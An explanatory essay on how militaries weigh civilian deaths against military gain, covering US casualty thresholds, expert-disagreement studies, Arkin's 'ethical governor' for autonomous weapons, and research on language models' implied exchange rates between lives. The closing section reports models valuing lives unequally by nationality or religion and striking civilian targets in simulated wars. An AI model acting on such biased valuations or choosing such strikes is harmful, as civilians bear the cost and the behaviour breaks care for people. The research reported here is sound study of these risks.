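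The limit on civilian deaths varied with the target and the campaign. Gersten remembers a limit of 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. In the campaign against Islamic State, the limit for most targets was zero until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report that found a strike at Hatra, Iraq, had violated that limit.

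Even when the threshold was zero, commanders could knowingly accept civilian deaths. Gersten, by then a deputy commander in the campaign, sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin to ask for a limit of 15. He says Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

In 2015 the threshold was still the "primary decision aid". The Pentagon stopped using thresholds in 2018 and removed them from its doctrine, but it continued to estimate casualties. Its spokesman said it had found the thresholds neither effective nor useful.

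### A trigger for review or an allowance

Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor and former army lawyer, argues that thresholds determined when a commander had to pass a decision to a superior, not how much harm was lawful. On this reading, killing four civilians to hit a lone sentry can break the proportionality rule even when the threshold is five, and a strike that exceeds the threshold can be lawful.

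The doctrine's wording supports Corn. It defines the threshold by what happens when the estimate exceeds it, and it states that the method does not change a commander's legal obligations. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, valued thresholds because they forced a discussion at the start of a campaign about how much harm was acceptable.

Critics fear that commanders will treat a number meant as a trigger as if it were an allowance for civilian deaths. The underlying tendency is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. In an experiment published in 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those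 who saw 65. If an irrelevant number can shift people's estimates, an official number from a commander's superiors may well affect what he regards as excessive.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. Gersten recalled that the early numbers were meant to let a general say, "NCV value of 6. There's 4. I'm in", and to let commanders tell the lawyers to stand down, which makes the numbers an allowance. The 2009 instruction's description of level 5 repeats the part of the fifth question about whether to refer the decision upwards but omits the part about whether the harm is excessive. The instruction restates the proportionality rule soon afterwards, but its quick guide for analysts has a box for comparing the estimate with the threshold and none for whether the harm is "excessive".

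Corn seems right about the legal purpose of the thresholds, and the critics are probably right about how some officers used them. Austin always gave his approval, which might mean that the review was a formality or that officers asked only when they had a strong case. Nobody can count the strikes that officers dropped because they were reluctant to disturb a general.

The level of the threshold mattered too. Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower thresholds led to less civilian harm. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a threshold of zero prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. By his reasoning, a quicker victory might save other civilians, but the number saved is much harder to predict than the number killed in the building next to a target. Similar arguments returned when journalists later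 reported far higher thresholds in Gaza.

### The exchange rate in a threshold

If officers treat a threshold as permission, it implies something about the exchange rate *w*, the weight of one civilian death. Let *B* be the military value of killing bin Laden and *L* that of killing a low-level commander, and treat every casualty as a death. Permission to kill 30 civilians along with bin Laden makes sense only if

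*B* − 30*w* ≥ 0, so *w* is at most *B*/30

A threshold of zero for the low-level commander means that even one civilian death is too many:

*L* − *w* < 0, so *w* is greater than *L*

Together, the two thresholds imply that bin Laden was worth more than thirty low-level commanders. Many people would accept that, so setting different thresholds for different targets is not in itself inconsistent. Changes over time in the threshold for the same kind of target are harder to explain. If the threshold for a low-level commander rises from zero to 5, the implied weight of a civilian falls from more than *L* to at most *L*/5, which means either that such commanders have become more important or that civilians now count for less.

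A threshold also ignores the chance of success. If there is only an even chance that bin Laden is in the building, permission for 30 deaths implies a weight of at most *B*/60 per death. When success is uncertain, a careful commander would demand a larger potential gain to justify the same number of deaths, as the proportionality rule presumably requires. If the threshold only triggers a review, none of these rates follows, because the superior can apply whatever weight seems right.

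### An experiment with lawyers, philosophers and officers

If competent people mostly agreed on how many civilian deaths are too many, officials could write that number into a threshold or a program. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they do. Legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two countries, and laypeople judged how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in hypothetical attacks on legitimate military targets. Daniel Statman, a philosopher at the University of Haifa, told the Israel Democracy Institute that these cases are less clear than deliberate attacks on civilians, which everyone recognises as murder.

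The study used three criteria of reliability. Convergence means that experts give similar answers to the same case. Sensitivity means that their answers change when a relevant fact changes, and robustness means that irrelevant influences do not affect their answers. Experts and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the laypeople. But the experts did not converge reasonably well on how many civilians an attack may kill.

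An example with three imaginary experts shows that these two results are compatible. Each expert divides the target's military value by the weight he or she gives to one civilian death.

| Expert | Weight of one death | Acceptable deaths, target worth 10 | Acceptable deaths, target worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Clara | 5 | 2 | 4 |

All three double their answer when the target becomes twice as valuable, so each is perfectly sensitive to the facts, but Anna still accepts ten times as many deaths as Clara. In 2000 the Yugoslavia tribunal's committee had expected lawyers and commanders to differ. *Unreliable Protection* suggests a deeper problem, because scholars of the ethics or law of war also disagree among themselves.

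The finding may not fully apply to real commanders, because people who answer a questionnaire have no staff, no superior and no responsibility for the result. Commanders who train together might agree more, though training might also lead them to agree on the wrong number.

### Error or a difference in values

The disagreement may be noise, meaning random variation in judgements that ought to be the same. A tired officer may accept eight deaths on Monday and three on Thursday for no good reason. If there is a right answer and the errors are independent, averaging many judgements cancels much of the error. An algorithm that applies the average every time will then do better than most individuals. It would also treat civilians in similar situations alike.

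To check for noise, researchers can give the same experts the same case again a month later. If Anna says 20 both times and Clara says 2 both times, their disagreement is stable. They may disagree about facts, such as how much the loss of a headquarters shortens a war, in which case better evidence could bring them closer. If they agree on the facts, their remaining disagreement is about values.

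*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024) reports an experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings. Their judgements responded to the relevant facts but also correlated strongly with their own ideological preferences, which suggests that their disagreement was not just noise. The correlation doesn't show whose preferences are right, or whether ideology also affected how the experts read the facts.

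When experts disagree about values, an average of their answers has no special authority. For the target worth 10, Anna, Ben and Clara accept 20, 5 and 2 deaths, and the mean is 9. But a programmer might just as reasonably average the weight each expert gives a civilian death, which comes to 2.5 and allows only 4 deaths. The median expert allows 5. Each method is consistent and uses the same three opinions, yet they would permit different strikes. Whoever picks the method or the experts therefore takes a side, and this exercise doesn't include the views of the civilians.

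Consistency still has some value, because soldiers and civilians can foresee the effects of a published rule and citizens can object to it. But if the rule accepts too many or too few civilian deaths for a given military gain, every strike repeats the error, whereas the errors of many different commanders at least partly offset one another. The same risk applies to any software meant to compute this trade-off, such as the "ethical governor" proposed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin.

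### The small-improvement argument

So far we have assumed that each expert has a precise exchange rate. Many people don't believe they have one, and philosophers who hold that some values are incommensurable say one may not exist. The American philosopher Ruth Chang developed the best-known argument for taking this possibility seriously, building on earlier work by Ronald de Sousa and Joseph Raz.

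Imagine a colonel who can bomb an ammunition depot at the edge of a town. The bomb will destroy the depot and kill eight civilians. If she holds fire, nobody in the town dies, but her side's offensive will start two weeks late. She knows all the facts, has thought hard about them, and judges neither option better than the other. To test whether the two options are equally good, suppose that a truck loaded with shells now parks beside the depot, and the same bomb would destroy it too without killing anyone else.

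1. Neither bombing the depot nor holding fire is better than the other.
2. Bombing the depot and the truck is better than bombing the depot alone.
3. If bombing the depot were exactly as good as holding fire, bombing the depot and the truck would be better than holding fire.
4. But it isn't better, because one truckload of shells does not settle whether eight people should die.
5. So bombing the depot and holding fire were not equally good.

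If the two options were equally good, even the smallest advantage to one should decide between them. Here it doesn't, so neither option seems better, and they don't seem equal. The colonel's preferences therefore violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness condition.

Chang thinks such options can still be compared. She says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, and she can still call it plainly worse to kill a thousand people for one truck. Using a range of weights instead of one gives a rough model of her view. Take the earlier strike, with a value of 7 − 4*w*, and suppose that any weight from 1 to 3 is reasonable. The strike is worth 3 at a weight of 1 and −5 at a weight of 3, so neither striking nor holding fire is better across the whole range. Adding half a unit of military gain changes these values to 3.5 and −4.5, so neither option is better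 across the range even then.

Critics usually dispute the fourth step. They suggest that one option may be better even though the colonel cannot tell which, just as a jeweller may be unable to tell which of two stones is heavier. But the jeweller can use a scale, and nobody has described an equivalent for the colonel. The British philosopher John Broome proposes instead that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", with no sharp boundary in cases like this. His account does without the fourth relation, but it doesn't supply a precise exchange rate either.

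### Commanders have to choose anyway

An economist may object that the colonel must either bomb or hold fire, and that either choice reveals a ranking. If she bombs, she has treated the depot as worth at least eight lives. An observer who saw enough of her decisions could estimate her exchange rate between lives and targets and program it into a machine.

The reply is right that everyone acts on some trade-off, whether or not they state it. But one choice shows only what she did that day. She might hold fire tomorrow in an identical case without having changed her mind, because she thought both options defensible. An observer who fits a single rate to her decisions gets an average that she may never have endorsed.

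A stronger objection from defenders of completeness is that incomplete preferences can lead a person into pointless losses. Suppose the colonel first plans to bomb the depot and the truck. She switches to holding fire, which she regards as no worse. After the truck has driven off, she switches again, to bombing the depot, which she regards as no worse than holding fire. Each switch seemed acceptable, but she ends up killing eight people for less than her first plan would have achieved. She can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She needs memory and some discipline to follow this rule, but she doesn't need an exchange rate.

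A program could follow the same policy. It could recommend a strike that comes out ahead at every reasonable weight, reject one that comes out behind at all of them, and send the rest to a person. People would still have to set the range of reasonable weights, and they would disagree about that too. The program would also need a default for when no one answers in time, which its designers would choose for every colonel who uses the system. Holding fire gives priority to the civilians near the target, possibly at the expense of the designers' own troops, while firing reverses that priority.

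## Arkin's ethical governor, a design for computing the trade-off

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known system for building limits on lethal force into a weapon. He called it the "ethical governor", after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. He published the design in a technical report in 2007 and in a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, in 2009. According to Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 for three years of work. He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers about lethal robots, the second on the design and the third on a prototype.

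### How the governor works

The governor sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes a shot, the governor lets it through, alters it or blocks it. It works from constraints, which are short logical statements that are true or false in a given situation. One constraint in the prototype prohibits a shot if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Constraints that express the law of war stay in place from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two people's permission. For each mission, officers load other constraints that express the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may fire.

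The software goes through these steps:

1. It classifies an object, for example as an enemy fighter, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty falls below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better look.
2. It checks every prohibition. A single violation blocks the shot.
3. It checks the obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. At least one has to apply.
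4. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would do an acceptable amount of harm.
5. It fires, or it reports which constraint prevented it from firing.

Even when the law allows an attack, the robot may carry it out only if an obligation applies, meaning that someone has ordered attacks on targets of that kind.

The search begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software goes through the release positions from which that weapon would work, discards any that would break a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" that releasing it from each of the others would cause. Carnage covers damage to buildings as well as casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. The software keeps the position with the least carnage and looks up whether the target justifies that much harm. If it doesn't, the software tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon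 is left, the robot holds fire.

The prototype used these limits:

| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | none |
| 2 | low |
| 3 | medium |
| 4 | medium |
| 5 (highest) | high |

This table is the closest thing in the design to an exchange rate between civilian lives and military gain. Arkin's team described its entries as purely hypothetical.

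### A worked example

Suppose a drone with one bomb and one missile finds an enemy convoy near a hospital. The chances of success below come from the prototype's invented weapon data, and the other numbers are made up for this example.

| Input | Value | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity of destroying the convoy | 2 out of 5 | an officer, before the mission |
| Most harm allowed at that rating | "low" | whoever wrote the table of limits |
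| Meaning of "low" and "medium" | 1 or 2 deaths; 3 to 9 deaths | whoever wrote the table of limits |
| Chance of destroying the convoy | bomb 90%, missile 20% | weapons data |
| Expected civilian deaths at the best permitted position | bomb 4, missile 1 | the software's prediction |

The software evaluates the bomb first. It discards the release positions that would damage the hospital. The best remaining position would kill four civilians, which counts as medium harm and is too much for a target rated 2. The software then evaluates the missile, which would kill one civilian, and fires it.

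The drone would have dropped the bomb if the officer had rated the convoy 3, and held fire if the rating had been 1. It would also have dropped the bomb if "low" had been redefined as up to five deaths. Sensors and weapons data supply only the predictions in the last two rows. The first three rows contain the value judgement, which people made before the drone took off.

The result is also not a rational choice in the sense of the highest expected value. Let *V* be the value of destroying the convoy and *w* the weight of one civilian death. Then

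expected value of the bomb = 0.9*V* − 4*w*

expected value of the missile = 0.2*V* − *w*

The missile is better than holding fire only if *w* is below 0.2*V*, and at any such weight the bomb is better still, so no value of *w* makes the missile the best option. It kills fewer people per shot but usually fails, so it would kill an average of five civilians for each convoy destroyed, compared with about 4.4 for the bomb. Arkin could correctly reply that the proportionality rule limits harm and does not require commanders to maximise anything. A careful officer might still see little point in killing someone for a one-in-five chance of destroying the convoy.

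Another weakness of the published procedure is that it stops at the first weapon that meets the limit, so at a rating of 3 it never considers the missile. If the missile had an 85 per cent chance of success and the bomb 90 per cent, the drone would still drop the bomb and kill three more people for a very small gain. Article 57, however, requires attackers to choose means that minimise civilian harm. Arkin's team said it wanted to minimise collateral damage, so this is probably an oversight. Programmers could fix it by making the software compare all the weapons before choosing one.

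### Overrides and simulated guilt

A human operator can overrule the governor, either stopping a shot it has approved or ordering one it has blocked. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility advisor" for the governor. Before a mission, this program explains to the operator what he is authorising and requires him to accept responsibility for it. If he later wants to fire a shot the governor has blocked, the advisor shows him which constraint he would be breaking, and a second person has to agree.

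The override records who ordered a blocked shot and why the software blocked it. That helps with accountability but does little to protect the people the strike would hit. The override also limits how well the governor can guard against bad human judgement, since two determined officers can overrule it.

Arkin added an "ethical adaptor", which compares the harm a strike did with the harm the software predicted. If the strike did more harm than expected, a number Arkin calls guilt goes up. Once this number passes certain levels, the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons for the rest of the mission. US forces did not routinely compare predicted and actual deaths in this way. But the adaptor depends on the robot's ability to count the dead, and an aircraft may not be able to see people under a collapsed building.

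### The case that machines could behave better than soldiers

In 2008 Arkin described his hypothesis to the *New York Times*: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He never claimed they would be perfect. Arkin argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target. It doesn't get frightened, angry or tired, and it doesn't want revenge for a dead friend. It may have better sensors than a soldier and can combine information from more sources. It could also record what the soldiers beside it do, which might make them behave better.

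Arkin's main evidence about soldiers came from a mental-health survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq in 2006.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
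| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 55% | 40% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so.

*In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the survey's results "staggering" and says they make Arkin's claim much more plausible than it first appears, since a robot only has to do better than the average soldier. The survey does support Arkin on anger, but it measured attitudes and mostly close-range abuse. A soldier kicking a detainee at a checkpoint is weak evidence about how a pilot or targeting officer decides whether to bomb a convoy, the kind of decision the governor computes. To support the comparison,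 researchers would need to know how often people and machines wrongly kill civilians in similar attacks.

A governor could also restrain people, for example by blocking a human pilot's shot at a hospital. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed weapons that block attacks on certain protected targets. Such systems would prevent some of the harm soldiers do in anger, without letting a machine start an attack.

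Some critics of autonomous weapons accept part of Arkin's case. In *Robots and Respect*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow concedes that the argument for letting machines choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged. He still thinks there is something ethically wrong with such targeting.

### What the researchers tested

Arkin's team tested the governor only in a computer simulation. In it, a drone flew over an area with two zones where it had permission to attack. The researchers set its control software to fire at every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to restrain.

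In one test, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. The scenario resembles a real 2006 case in which US forces watched a large group of suspected Taliban at a funeral in Afghanistan and did not fire. In another test, a convoy stood between a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It allowed the strike because the convoy's rating permitted limited harm.

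These tests showed that the program could apply its rules to the facts it received. The researchers assumed that sensors would one day tell fighters from civilians accurately, and they invented the weapon data and the limits on harm. They did not measure how often the governor was wrong or compare it with soldiers making the same decisions.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing such weapons, and that any case for a ban must outweigh them. Much depends on whether the weapons would reliably obey the law. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) argues that those who want to permit them must prove that they would, while supporters of a ban must prove most of their other objections. Arkin's simulations could not prove reliable compliance, because they assumed accurate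 identification.

### Reducing harm and deciding whether it is worth it

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who became the best-known spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, divides proportionality into two problems. The easy one is how to attack with the least civilian harm, and the hard one is whether to attack at all, given the harm that remains.

Sharkey's easy problem compares deaths with deaths, so a computer can rank a release position that would kill four people against another that would kill one. The hard problem compares deaths with military advantage, and Sharkey argues that no objective measure exists for this. A commander has to rely on experience and an understanding of the particular situation, which a machine does not have. A machine that always finds the least harmful attack may therefore be unable to tell whether that attack is proportionate.

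The governor's search through weapons and positions addresses the easy problem. For the hard one, it looks up the answer in a table that people filled in. Sharkey is right that the software does not weigh the lives against the gain, but Arkin doesn't need it to. In a later paper for the United Nations, he wrote that a human is still in the loop at the highest level, because someone gives the robot its mission. So the disagreement is about whether a person can make the judgement properly before knowing which people will be near which target.

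### The commander's judgement before launch

Lawyers disagree about this too. Article 57 addresses the people who plan or decide upon an attack, so the proportionality rule binds the person who sends a machine, not the machine itself. Commanders have always decided before the moment of impact. Someone who launches a cruise missile, for example, judges proportionality at launch and relies on the situation staying much the same during the flight.

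Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, extended this reasoning to autonomous weapons in a 2013 reply to their critics. He doubted that machines would soon be able to assess military advantage themselves, but he thought a commander could set a cautious limit on civilian harm for each type of target. A low enough limit will block some lawful attacks but allow few, if any, unlawful ones.

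The German lawyer Sebastian Wuschka rejected this kind of solution in Völkerrechtsblog's *Proportionality assessments under IHL* (2015). He argued that nobody can foresee every situation on a battlefield, and that a number assigned to a type of target doesn't measure what the rule requires an attacker to weigh. The death of a senior leader may be worth more than that of another soldier, and how much more depends on the state of the whole conflict. He also considered a weapon that picks at random among the decisions its rules of engagement allow, since human commanders also decide differently from one another. He thought this would conflict with the human right not to be killed arbitrarily.

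Wuschka also claims more broadly that the law requires human conscience. He relies on the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people in war under "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience even where no treaty applies. This argument seems weaker than his argument about changing circumstances, because a commander who fills in the table also has a conscience, and the clause does not specify when he must consult it.

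The duty to cancel an attack is a harder problem for Schmitt. At the Grdelica bridge, a passenger train appeared after the attack had begun. A governor with good sensors might detect the train and recalculate the expected deaths. It would have more difficulty detecting that the bridge no longer mattered if the enemy had retreated by another road. Only people with a wider view of the war would know that, and they would have to send the weapon that information.

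The longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that an officer's rating of a target will be out of date. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each hour that something will make the rating too high. The chance that it is still right is 95 per cent after one hour, but only about 29 per cent (0.95 to the power of 24) after a day. A commander's advance judgement can plausibly cover a missile that flies for ten minutes over an area he has just surveyed. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that patrols for a week, unless someone keeps updating the weapon's limits or can call it back. A low limit on expected civilian deaths helps only partly, because once a target has no military value, even one expected death is excessive.

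### Whether moral judgement can become code

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two objections that are supposed to hold however good the technology becomes. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out the first as follows:

1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, people must be able to codify moral judgement, that is, to reduce it to a complete set of rules.
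2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that mechanically applying any moral code, however subtle, will eventually seem wrong in some case. Jonathan Dancy went further and argued that good judgement responds to particular situations and does not rest on general principles. Others accept moral principles but think that applying them already requires judgement.

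Arkin's cemetery rule illustrates McDowell's point. The law forbids attacks on cultural property, but the prototype's rule forbids attacks on anyone close to it, so fighters could gain permanent protection by camping among the graves. The rule would also stop protecting the mourners once they walked a little way from the cemetery, even if civilians were walking with them. Programmers could add exceptions, but McDowell would expect each new version to fail somewhere else. Schieman (2022) quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which may explain why experienced officers can't simply write their judgement down.

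The first premise looks weaker. Machine learning lets a program find patterns in many examples without anyone listing the rules. Philosophical Disquisitions argues that Purves and his co-authors overlooked this. It also mentions a more remote possibility, copying the structure of a human brain. Purves and his co-authors could answer that a program can imitate moral judgements without making them. They doubt that any machine could have the consciousness or practical wisdom that real judgement may require.

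How often a machine makes mistakes may matter more than whether it really judges. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier and machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but is slow and chooses a morally inappropriate target 20 per cent of the time. The machine cannot reason morally but chooses such a target only 5 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about facts and in carrying out decisions, and they give this some weight.

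Who bears the mistakes matters as well as the total. If the machine's 50 mistakes all involved farmers carrying tools that look like rifles, those farmers might be in more danger than before. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend autonomous weapons on the condition that they distribute the risks of war fairly. They compare these weapons to other engineered systems, which society permits if their failures stay within a tolerable level. On their view, the farmers could object even if the machine saved lives overall.

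### Attempts to model or learn proportionality since 2023

Researchers have kept trying to make proportionality something a computer can assess. In 2023 Clara Maathuis and Sabarathinam Chockalingam built two Bayesian networks, which represent how uncertain factors affect one another and calculate the resulting probabilities. One network classifies an attack as proportionate or disproportionate, and the other assigns it a degree of proportionality. Maathuis and Chockalingam based the networks on existing literature and demonstrated how they work. Such a demonstration can show that a model gives sensible answers in chosen cases, but not that the answers are right, because there is no agreed set of correct answers.

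In the same year, Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers published a formal model of a military device that follows the law of war. Like Arkin's governor, the model specifies how such a device should reason, but it does not show how a real weapon would perform in combat.

In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called ASIMOV to develop benchmarks for autonomous military systems. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to deal with it. ASIMOV does not build weapons. It could supply the kind of test that Arkin's team lacked, but someone still has to decide which responses score well.

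A learned system has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Suppose that one program is trained on the answers of Anna, the imaginary expert who accepted 20 deaths for a target worth 10, and another on those of Clara, who accepted 2. Each program might match its own expert on every new case, and so score 100 per cent for accuracy, although the two would permit very different strikes. An officer can at least see the limit in Arkin's table and object to it. A learned system may contain no single number that anyone could inspect, and the same is true of the language models that researchers have since tested on choices between lives.

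### Killing for the right reasons

The second objection by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a machine that always chose correctly. They argue that people who decide matters of life and death in war must act for the right reasons. Just war theory has long required a state to go to war with the right intention, and they extend this principle to each soldier's decision to kill. They also argue that a machine cannot act for reasons at all, since it has nothing like a human attitude towards the considerations that count for or against an act. They conclude that letting a machine make these decisions is wrong in at least one respect, whatever the result.

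They support the argument with the example of a sociopathic soldier who obeys orders, attacks only lawful targets and respects proportionality, but doesn't care about the suffering he causes. They also discuss a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets, but does so out of hatred. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, even if he never broke a rule. If so, they conclude, people should be uneasy about autonomous weapons too.

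The examples are persuasive partly because such men are dangerous. A racist who has killed only lawfully so far may kill unlawfully when nobody is watching. Purves and his co-authors stipulate that their sociopath follows the rules, but it is hard to ignore the risk that he will break them. A machine feels no hatred, so it resembles the sociopath more than the racist, but unlike a machine, the sociopath could decide to stop following the rules. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, uses the comparison with soldiers to defend machines. Real soldiers sometimes act for bad reasons, and Young thinks it morally preferable to use a machine that cannot.

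The people at risk might also care more about surviving than about anyone's motives. A family living next to a target would probably choose a machine that errs 5 per cent of the time over a well-meaning soldier who errs 20 per cent of the time. Purves and his co-authors largely allow for this, calling their objection a strong reason against autonomous weapons but one that a large enough moral improvement could outweigh. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be an improvement on an ordinary one, although their objection applies only to the smarter mine. They do not say how many additional deaths would outweigh the value of having a human act for the right reasons.

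*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, puts more weight on the machine's inability to understand the value of the life it takes. This brings its argument closer to the dignity argument and raises the same question about artillery shells, which also can't understand the value of a life.

A defender of autonomous weapons can also look for the reasons in the people who command them. An officer may order attacks on convoys to protect a town, and may set a low limit on civilian deaths because he cares about the people who live nearby. Military institutions already work partly this way, since commanders decide on operations for reasons that the soldiers carrying them out may not share or even know. James Simpson (2024) also rejects the argument as unsound in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*.

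Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, argues that the objection is confused because critics treat the weapon as making real decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. In Robillard's view, the weapon is either a human institution in physical form, carrying out what designers and commanders have decided, or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, people should examine the reasons of those who built and used it. If it is an agent, it can bear responsibility itself and may even have rights.

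Arkin's governor belongs clearly on the institutional side. If it kills the people in the taxi, it does so because one person rated the convoy 2 and another decided that a taxi's passengers counted as low collateral damage, and both can be asked for their reasons. With a learned system, the commander may be able to say only that the software did well in tests, which is a reason to use the system but doesn't explain why this convoy was worth those passengers' lives.

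## Language models asked to trade lives and choose targets

Arkin's governor looks up its limits on civilian harm in a table that people filled in. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such table. Its developers train it to predict text from huge numbers of documents, then adjust it so that people find its answers helpful. Yet when someone makes it choose which of two groups of people to save, it picks one, and enough of these choices imply an exchange rate between lives that nobody programmed. Some researchers have tried to measure such rates. Others have put models in charge of imaginary countries at war and recorded which targets they bombed.

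### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which "implied state of the world" they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes in the main experiment ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers tested 18 open-source models, from families such as Llama and Qwen, and five proprietary ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models favour whichever comes first.

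The answers to a single question often vary, so the researchers treated each outcome's value as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². For outcomes X and Y,

chance of choosing X over Y = Φ((μ<sub>X</sub> − μ<sub>Y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>X</sub>² + σ<sub>Y</sub>²))

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 per cent, 1 becomes about 84 per cent and 2 about 98 per cent. A computer then searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's answers. If no set of values fits well, the model's choices don't follow any consistent ranking.

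The fit was good for the larger models. Mazeika and colleagues found circular preferences, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, in fewer than 1 per cent of triples for the largest models. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected value.

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes that specified how many people from a given country were saved from terminal illness. They fitted a curve for each country:

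value of saving *N* people = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

The rate between two groups is the ratio of their sizes when their values are equal. In an invented example, *a* is 1 for both Japan and the United States, while *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person is then worth 2.3. Saving ten Americans is worth ln(10), also about 2.3, so the rate is ten Americans to one Japanese person.

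That is roughly the rate the researchers derived for GPT-4o. In *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a blog post that uses a similar method, Arctotherium puts the full range in the original results at about twenty to one, with Nigerian lives valued most and American lives least. By the same method, GPT-4o's answers implied that one atheist was worth about ten Christians.

These rates compare lives with other lives, so they don't measure *w*, the weight of a civilian death against military gain. The logarithm would also be a strange way to count the dead in a war, because a planner who used it would regard a rise from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 as no worse than a rise from one death to two.

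### Simulated wars and the targets models chose

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied choices closer to those a commander makes. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict, 30 each with GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each copy chose three actions per turn from a list of 30, including diplomatic messages, cyber operations and strikes on 15 kinds of target. He set equal numbers of simulations in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

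Drinkall counted strikes on purely civilian targets and on "dual-use" ones, which serve both civilians and the military. He gave each target a casualty figure, averaged from three real attacks of the past decade. The dual-use figures run from 5 for a bridge to 30 for a railway station, and the civilian ones from 64 for an airport to 221 for a residential city. The measure, called the "simulated non-combatant casualty value", takes its name from the US casualty threshold. US officers set that threshold before a strike, but Drinkall calculated his value from the targets the models chose.

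| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty figure, turns 1–4 | Average casualty figure, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

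The law forbids attacks on civilians as such, so no exchange rate could justify the strikes in the third column. These strikes were fairly rare, though. In each simulation, six countries took three actions per turn for 14 turns, or 252 actions in total. Choosing at random from the list would have produced 42 strikes on civilians per simulation, but even Llama 3.1 made fewer than four.

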